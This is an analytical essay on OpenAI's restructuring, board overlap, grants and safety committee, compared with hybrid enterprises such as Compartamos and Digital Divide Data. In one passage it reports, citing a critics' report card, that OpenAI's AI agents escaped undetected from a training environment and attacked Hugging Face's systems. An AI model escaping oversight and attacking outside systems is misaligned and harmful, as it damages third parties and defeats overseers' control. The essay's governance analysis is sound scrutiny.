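Ebrahim wrote in February that the nonprofit's board, with a 26 percent stake, had in effect "given up nearly three-quarters of its control". This confuses a share of the company's value with the power to choose its directors. In many companies the two go together, because each share carries a vote for the board. At OpenAI Group the right to appoint directors belongs to the Class N shares, so the Foundation could own 5 percent and still appoint every director. Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2 percent and had full control. In May, Ebrahim described the loss as nearly three-quarters of the nonprofit's "ownership" rather than its control, but even that assumes that the nonprofit had owned the whole company.

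The size of the Foundation's stake does matter in one way, because it affects how easily other shareholders could remove directors. Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders can do this by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. Shareholders could remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation would appoint the replacements. But such a vote will become easier to win if OpenAI Group issues more shares and dilutes the Foundation's stake.

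The nonprofit lost more control when the scope of its authority narrowed. Its board used to manage the business and could put the mission first in any decision. OpenAI Group's board now makes most decisions, and outside safety and security it may balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Teodora Groza notes in *Musk v. Altman* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 to put advertising in ChatGPT. If the Foundation thought advertising harmed the mission but was not a safety matter, it could replace directors but could not simply veto the plan.

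Ebrahim's comparison with Health Net concerns ownership as well as control. Health Net was a nonprofit health maintenance organization in California that became a for-profit insurer in 1992. Regulators required it to transfer 80 percent of its equity to a separate nonprofit health foundation. Ebrahim writes that the foundation then had majority control. The OpenAI nonprofit's 26 percent stake looks low by that standard. But Health Net was itself the nonprofit, whereas OpenAI had spent six years giving investors and employees claims on its subsidiary's profits, which reduced what the nonprofit could keep.

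A fairer test would compare the new stake and the warrant with the value of what the nonprofit gave up. OpenAI has not published enough about the caps or the warrant for outsiders to do this. Delaware hired its own financial adviser to examine the deal, and California's agreement relies on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Ebrahim reasonably asks both states to publish why they approved it.

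### Two boards, mostly the same people

The Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors offers little protection if the same people sit on both boards. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Suppose that board approves a product that would raise revenue but might not serve the mission. The Foundation could replace the directors responsible, but those directors would hold nearly all the votes on the Foundation's board. Ebrahim asks how such a board can oversee itself.

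OpenAI says that sharing directors between the two boards avoids "fragmented governance". The directors' complaints about candor in 2023 partly support this argument, because someone who sits on both boards should learn more. But as an observer, Kolter can get the same information without a vote on OpenAI Group's board or a duty to its shareholders.

The states required the Foundation to have a second director who serves only on its board within a year. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined its board. This met the condition about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, calls this "the bare minimum". Two finance executives had joined both the Foundation's and the company's boards in July, so only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not sit on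 both.

Christiano's appointment was still an improvement. OpenAI had said an existing director would leave OpenAI Group's board, but it brought in a safety specialist instead, which is closer to what Not For Private Gain had asked for. The states' conditions also reserve two seats for directors with no duty to shareholders, which is close to the guaranteed seats in Pache, Battilana and Spencer's model, but those two directors cannot outvote the other nine.

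The *OpenAI Report Card* also alleges conflicts of interest. It reports that Altman's personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. It adds that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. These holdings are a good reason for independent oversight, but they do not show that anyone acted against the mission.

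The Foundation now has a financial interest in OpenAI Group's growth. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could lead the safety committee to favor speed where the public would benefit from caution. According to OpenAI, however, the payoff depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a rushed release that later damaged the company would not help, although the Foundation still has an incentive to favor growth.

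### Grants and safety decisions

The nonprofit's activity shrank when the business began. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to Fortune (2026). It paid $7.6 million in grants in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that nearly all of the 2025 money went to 208 US nonprofits, whose work included technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans.

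By the end of 2025 the Foundation had about $167 billion in assets, more than any other US charity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the tax filing, breaks this down into $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The Foundation gave about 2.5 cents in grants in 2025 for every $100 of assets.

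That ratio makes the Foundation look less generous than it was. It had begun the year with about $14 million, and it had held its new stake, which was in shares rather than cash, for only two months. Its giving has since grown. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported in December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months, about 0.6 percent of its assets, and had paid out several hundred million. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chairman, Taylor (2025), had announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against AI's risks, but gave no timetable.

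The Foundation's grants are a poor test of whether OpenAI is following this mission, because the Foundation could pay for excellent medical research while OpenAI Group developed AGI recklessly. Some critics are more concerned about who directs the Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition formed to oppose the loss of nonprofit control, asking whether the Foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

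The safety committee's decisions would be a better test, but outsiders can see little of them. Neither Ebrahim nor Not For Private Gain cites a release the committee has halted, and California's agreement does not require the committee to publish its decisions. If the committee never stops a release, the company may be careful, or the committee may lack the time and staff to find problems. Not For Private Gain doubted that part-time directors could do the job without full-time staff and outside experts.

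The *OpenAI Report Card* offers more worrying evidence, though it was written by critics and is not always exact. It claims in one place that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, and in another that this took roughly two years. The restructuring was only a year old, so some of the closures must have come earlier. The report also describes an incident, made public in July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped undetected from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general is investigating. The safety committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, so the incident raises doubts about its oversight, but it does not show that anyone put profit before safety.

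### "Governance theatre"

The law scholars Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur doubt that any hybrid structure like OpenAI's can work. In *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in January 2026, they described such hybrids as "governance theatre". They argue that OpenAI lacks both the safeguards of a traditional charity, which has a board independent of commercial interests and a mission that others can enforce, and those of an ordinary company, whose directors answer to investors and must fear a takeover. As a result, in their view, the nonprofit gives OpenAI a good reputation while the business raises capital, and neither restrains the other.

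Altman's return in 2023, which they cite, does support their view. They also quote a 2017 diary entry in which Brockman wrote that he could not say "that we are committed to the non-profit", and they take this as an admission that the two commitments are incompatible. But the entry shows only that one founder doubted OpenAI's commitment, not that every hybrid must fail.

The restructuring counts against their argument. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it later dropped the plan after pressure from two attorneys general. They had authority over OpenAI because it was a charity, and would have had much less over an ordinary company. The nonprofit form did restrain the business, although state officials had to enforce that restraint.

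### The Musk verdict and the planned share listing

The trial in Musk's lawsuit did not resolve whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk had donated about $38 million and claimed that OpenAI had accepted the money on the condition that it remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He asked the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict.

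*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) stresses that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against drift. It does show how hard it is for a private individual to enforce a charity's purpose, which leaves enforcement mostly to the attorneys general. Musk said he would appeal, but Murray and Andhov expect the appeal court to consider only a narrow legal question, such as when he should have realized that OpenAI had changed.

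At the time of the verdict, OpenAI was preparing to list its shares at the end of 2026, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. In October, the *OpenAI Report Card* still described the listing as a future event, and reported that ten state attorneys general had asked the US securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before it took place. A listing would not in itself take away the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but Ebrahim expects it to increase the pressure on OpenAI Group to make money for its shareholders.

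## How does OpenAI differ from the social enterprises behind the theory?

The theory of mission drift is based mostly on small organizations that help people they can name, such as borrowers and trainees. OpenAI promises to benefit all of humanity, most of whom it will never deal with, and some of its mistakes could be impossible to undo. Both differences make it harder for a board to notice drift. OpenAI's dependence on investors is less unusual among social enterprises. The Mexican microlender Compartamos went through a similar change of structure before listing its shares in 2007.

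### Integrated or differentiated?

OpenAI partly fits both types of hybrid that Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair described. Integrated hybrids have customers who are also their beneficiaries, while differentiated hybrids sell to people other than their beneficiaries.

OpenAI looks integrated if building AI is the mission. Subscribers pay for the same models that are supposed to bring the benefits, so a student who learns algebra from ChatGPT is both a customer and a beneficiary, like a borrower at Los Andes. Drift would then appear in the product, for example if OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking instead of helping them. The board should watch what the company releases, who can afford it and whether it leaves users worse off. Revenue would be a poor guide because a habit-forming product may sell well.

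OpenAI looks differentiated if its beneficiaries are all of humanity. AI will affect many people who never pay for it, and their interests can conflict with those of customers. A software company may want a more capable model immediately, while people who will never use the model would be safer if OpenAI tested it for longer. Managers will tend to put customers first, so the board needs members who speak for everyone else. It should also track how much of the business's wealth reaches them. The Foundation's grants fit the differentiated model, since the business creates the wealth and the Foundation gives it away, much as the consulting firm Streetwize pays for Mobile School.

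The differentiated type describes OpenAI's beneficiaries better, but the governance suited to that type is not enough for OpenAI. Street children lose some funding if Streetwize does badly, whereas OpenAI's product could injure people who never bought it, and no amount of grant money would make up for that. OpenAI's board therefore has to monitor the product as closely as an integrated hybrid's board would, but on behalf of outsiders. The safety committee's power to stop a release partly meets this need.

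### Beneficiaries who are not customers

*The Role of Social Enterprise and Hybrid Organizations* (2017), by the law professor Ofer Eldar, explains why it matters whether an organization trades with the people it serves. Eldar defines "social enterprise" more narrowly than most scholars do, as a business that commits to dealing with its beneficiaries as customers, workers or suppliers. By that definition, OpenAI is a hybrid but not a social enterprise.

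Trade gives an organization a reason to learn about its beneficiaries. A charity that gives money away can survive even if the money does no good, but a lender that wants its money back has to find out what the borrower can repay and what help she needs. Eldar calls this the "measurement role" of social enterprises. Trade also gives outsiders something to check. It is fairly cheap to confirm that the lender made the loan and that the borrower was poor, but expensive to find out whether the loan improved her family's life.

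A company could still drop its poorer customers, so Eldar describes ways to hold it to its commitment. It can seek certification, sign a contract with a nonprofit or give a nonprofit control. At Cafédirect, a British hot drinks company, an Oxfam subsidiary and a cooperative of growers hold a "guardian share" that can block a takeover or any other proposal. The Foundation's special shares in OpenAI Group look similar in form. But Cafédirect's growers sell to the company and know what it pays them, whereas most of humanity has no dealings with OpenAI that would show whether it is keeping its promise.

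OpenAI could not solve this problem by finding more customers, because safety is a public good. If OpenAI prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, whether or not they have paid. Eldar, who does not discuss OpenAI, makes the same point about environmentally friendly firms. They cannot trade with everyone who breathes cleaner air, so they have few ways to judge how much good they do. He adds that studies of microfinance find clearer benefits for borrowers than for the communities around them.

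However, trade protects beneficiaries better from neglect than from exploitation. A lender that knows its borrowers well can also work out how much it can charge them. Eldar acknowledges this danger and suggests industry standards, the nonprofit form or ownership by the beneficiaries as remedies.

### What a board can count

*Bowing Before Dual Gods* (Smith and Besharov, 2017) follows Digital Divide Data, the Cambodian outsourcing company, through its first ten years. The company hired disadvantaged young people to do data entry, paid for their education and helped them "graduate" into better jobs. In 2005 its leaders set separate three-year social and business goals. The social goals included moving 100 more operators into jobs that paid at least $100 a month, and the business goals included annual revenue of $1 million. The company counted hires, graduates, scholarships and promotions,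 and kept separate accounts for its social and business sides.

In 2008 a planned review found that the business was covering its operating costs and that training and promotions were going well. But the company had made little progress in spreading its model elsewhere. Board members called for more social impact, and the leaders began to compare possible new locations, including India, where they already had a business partner, and Kenya, where the need seemed greater. The board changed course because the company had written down a broader goal and set a date for checking it, not because hires or graduates had fallen.

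OpenAI's board can set goals and dates too, but it cannot count the rare catastrophes it prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless laboratory has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a careful one has a 0.2 percent chance. The careless laboratory would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, compared with 99 percent for the careful one. After five such years, a board would have learned very little about which kind of laboratory it was running.

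The board can track substitute measures, such as near misses, failed safety tests and delayed releases. These are worth tracking, but managers choose many of the tests, and a fall in reported incidents may mean only that staff are reporting fewer. Digital Divide Data's figures were also imperfect, since some graduates might have found good jobs without the company. Still, if it had stopped hiring disadvantaged people, its next report would have shown the change.

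Digital Divide Data was also able to make mistakes and recover from them. In its early years it favored the social mission so heavily that in 2004 a new director warned it would run out of cash within three months. Its leaders then concentrated on the business, and after the 2008 review they turned back toward social impact. Smith and Besharov argue that the company kept both goals because it could experiment, while "guardrails", such as directors with different expertise and separate goals for the business and the social mission, kept it from going too far toward either.

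OpenAI can learn from most of its errors in the same way. It can withdraw a model that gives bad advice, or remove advertising that drives users away. But it could not repair an error that killed large numbers of people or put an AI system permanently beyond human control. The guardrails must prevent even the first error of that kind, when the board has no earlier one to learn from.

### Investors, staff and rivals

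Companies under a nonprofit's control usually have trouble selling shares. According to Eldar, investors fear that the nonprofit will sacrifice profit to a mission whose results nobody can verify. At Triodos, a Dutch bank whose voting rights belong to a foundation, the return on equity was a moderate 5.5 percent in 2015. The results of OpenAI's mission are even harder to verify, yet investors have supplied tens of billions of dollars. They may have expected profits large enough to leave them plenty even if the mission was costly, or expected the mission to cost them little. In 2024 they made some of their money conditional on an end to the profit caps, which reduced what the mission could cost them.

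Funders can also attach conditions that help a mission. When the Skoll Foundation gave Digital Divide Data $1 million in 2008, it specified that the money was for expanding the company's social impact. OpenAI has had no donor large enough to balance its investors in this way.

OpenAI's staff also had different incentives. Digital Divide Data's operators were its main beneficiaries, so when they formed a union and complained of exploitation, they were pressing the company to take better care of the people it was meant to help. Its managers changed personnel policies in response. OpenAI's employees gain when their equity rises in value, whether or not humanity benefits, and they helped reverse Altman's dismissal. Digital Divide Data, by contrast, could ask a general manager to resign for repeatedly putting efficiency ahead of its operators' development.

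OpenAI also differs in how competitors affect its mission. Digital Divide Data shared work with an Indian outsourcing firm and trained outsiders to copy its model, because another company that hired poor people would advance its mission. A careful rival could advance OpenAI's mission too, but a careless one could endanger the people OpenAI is supposed to benefit. OpenAI's managers can therefore argue that slowing down for safety would only let a worse company take the lead. This argument may sometimes be correct, but it also supports what investors want, so directors would need independent information about rivals to judge it.

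### Compartamos

Compartamos began in 1990 as a nonprofit that made very small loans to poor women, mainly in rural Mexico. CGAP (2007), a microfinance body that had given it $2 million, studied its later development in detail. By 2000 Compartamos had 60,000 borrowers and wanted commercial funding to grow faster. The nonprofit and other investors therefore set up a for-profit finance company, paying about $6 million for their shares, and moved the lending into it. By the end of 2006 the company had a banking license and 616,000 borrowers.

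Just before the listing, the nonprofit owned 39.2 percent of the company. ACCION, a nonprofit that supports microlenders around the world, held 18.1 percent through a fund, and the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, held 10.6 percent. Together, these three shareholders, all with development goals, owned about two-thirds. Directors and managers owned 23.7 percent, and other private Mexican investors held the rest.

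On April 20, 2007, the shareholders sold about 30 percent of the bank for roughly $450 million. The bank received nothing, because it issued no new shares. The nonprofit received more than $100 million, which it planned to spend mainly on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. ACCION received about $135 million, the International Finance Corporation $40 million, and private shareholders more than $150 million. CGAP calculates that the original investment had earned about 100 percent a year for eight years.

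High interest rates had made the shares valuable. In 2005 Compartamos earned about 86 percent a year on its loans, and its borrowers paid more than 100 percent once tax was added. The median for microlenders worldwide was 31 percent. Part of the gap came from costs, because Compartamos made unusually small loans and a small loan takes almost as much work as a large one. The company also earned a 55 percent return on shareholders' equity. CGAP estimates that even with a 15 percent return, which was normal for a Mexican bank, it would have needed to charge 68 percent before tax.

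CGAP thought the high rates were defensible while Compartamos was a nonprofit. Existing borrowers paid more than necessary, but all the profit went toward reaching new borrowers or helping the poor in other ways. After 2000, part of the profit belonged to private investors. The number of borrowers grew faster, by 46 percent a year compared with 24 percent before. But CGAP doubted that Compartamos needed such high rates to pay for this growth, since it could have borrowed more or sold shares to social investors. CGAP was most troubled that the three development-minded shareholders, who held a clear majority, had not insisted on giving borrowers' interests more weight.

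Others were harsher. Muhammad Yunus, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Grameen Bank, the microlender he founded, considered Compartamos no better than a loan shark, the Star Tribune (2008) reported. Jonathan Lewis, the founder of a microfinance fund, argued in *Microloan Sharks*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that competition would not lower interest rates soon, because poor borrowers have little bargaining power and often no other lender nearby. He also blamed poor management, noting that Compartamos's operating expenses were 36 percent of its loans, compared with a worldwide median of 15 percent. This part of his case is weak. CGAP found that the company's cost per borrower was low, and that the percentage looked high because the loans were so small.

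The founders, Danel and Labarthe, defended themselves in 2008 in *A Letter to Our Peers*. They wrote that microfinance had to be financially sustainable and that economic value was a consequence of social value. They also said there was no agreement on how much profit was appropriate, according to NextBillion's *Mexican microfinance institution Compartamos breaks silence on IPO* (2008). Their supporters expected the listing to attract commercial investors who could finance loans for many more poor people.

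In a later randomized trial, Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman (2015, *Microcredit Impacts*) studied an expansion of Compartamos's group lending at an annual rate of 110 percent. Using more than 16,000 household surveys, they found no evidence of transformative effects on 37 outcomes, including income and well-being, an average of 27 months later. Their earlier working paper, *Win Some Lose Some?* (2013), described the average effects as "some good and little harm". These results count against claims that the loans ruined borrowers or transformed their lives. They do not settle the argument about profit, because the trial did not compare these loans with cheaper ones.

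It is also unclear whether Compartamos had drifted away from poor borrowers. Its average loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, but CGAP notes that almost all clients chose the largest loan when given a choice. Ten years later, Eldar thought it fair to call Compartamos a standard profit-maximizing firm.

The Compartamos case bears directly on OpenAI's planned share listing. CGAP reports that the development-minded shareholders fell slightly below a majority after the sale, though Eldar describes them as still in control. The OpenAI Foundation is better protected because it would keep its right to appoint directors. But Compartamos set its high interest rates years before the listing, when those shareholders had enough votes to object. Similarly, the Foundation's secure voting rights will not protect OpenAI's mission if it is reluctant to use them.

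Buyers also paid a high price for Compartamos's shares, about 27 times its annual profit, so they could expect a good return only if profits rose sharply. CGAP predicted that they would have little patience with lower interest rates. Investors who pay a high price for OpenAI's shares would have similar reasons to oppose a costly delay.

CGAP partly blamed itself. Its 1996 grant had set no limits on interest rates or profits, because CGAP had never seriously considered that Compartamos might earn so much. OpenAI foresaw enormous profits and set limits in advance, but it later gave up those limits.

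### The Inquirer, Patagonia and BRAC

Scholars have also compared OpenAI with the Philadelphia Inquirer, the clothing company Patagonia and the Bangladeshi development organization BRAC, all of which combine a business with nonprofit ownership. Each shares a different feature with OpenAI, but none has had to satisfy investors on the same scale.

The Inquirer's legal form is the most similar to OpenAI's. In 2016 its owner, the philanthropist Gerry Lenfest, gave the newspaper to a nonprofit now called the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. The newspaper operates as a public benefit corporation, so it is a useful precedent for putting such a corporation under a nonprofit. However, the institute owns the whole newspaper and supports it with donations, so the institute does not have to weigh the public's interest against that of outside shareholders.

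Patagonia is closer to OpenAI in whom it tries to benefit, since people can gain from a cleaner environment without buying its clothes. In 2017 Eldar wrote that its owner appeared willing to accept lower returns to pay for its environmental mission. Five years later the founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family transferred the voting shares to a trust and the remaining shares to a nonprofit that uses the dividends to protect the environment. OpenAI's special shares also separate control from wealth, but its investors and employees expect to profit from their shares, whereas the Chouinards gave theirs away.

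BRAC resembles the OpenAI Foundation in using business income for charitable work. It owns companies such as the craft retailer Aarong, which help pay for its programs. It also makes very small loans to poor rural women and provides schooling and training. BRAC therefore has a large charitable staff, who would probably notice and object if the businesses began to take priority. OpenAI's nonprofit did little comparable work itself once the business began.
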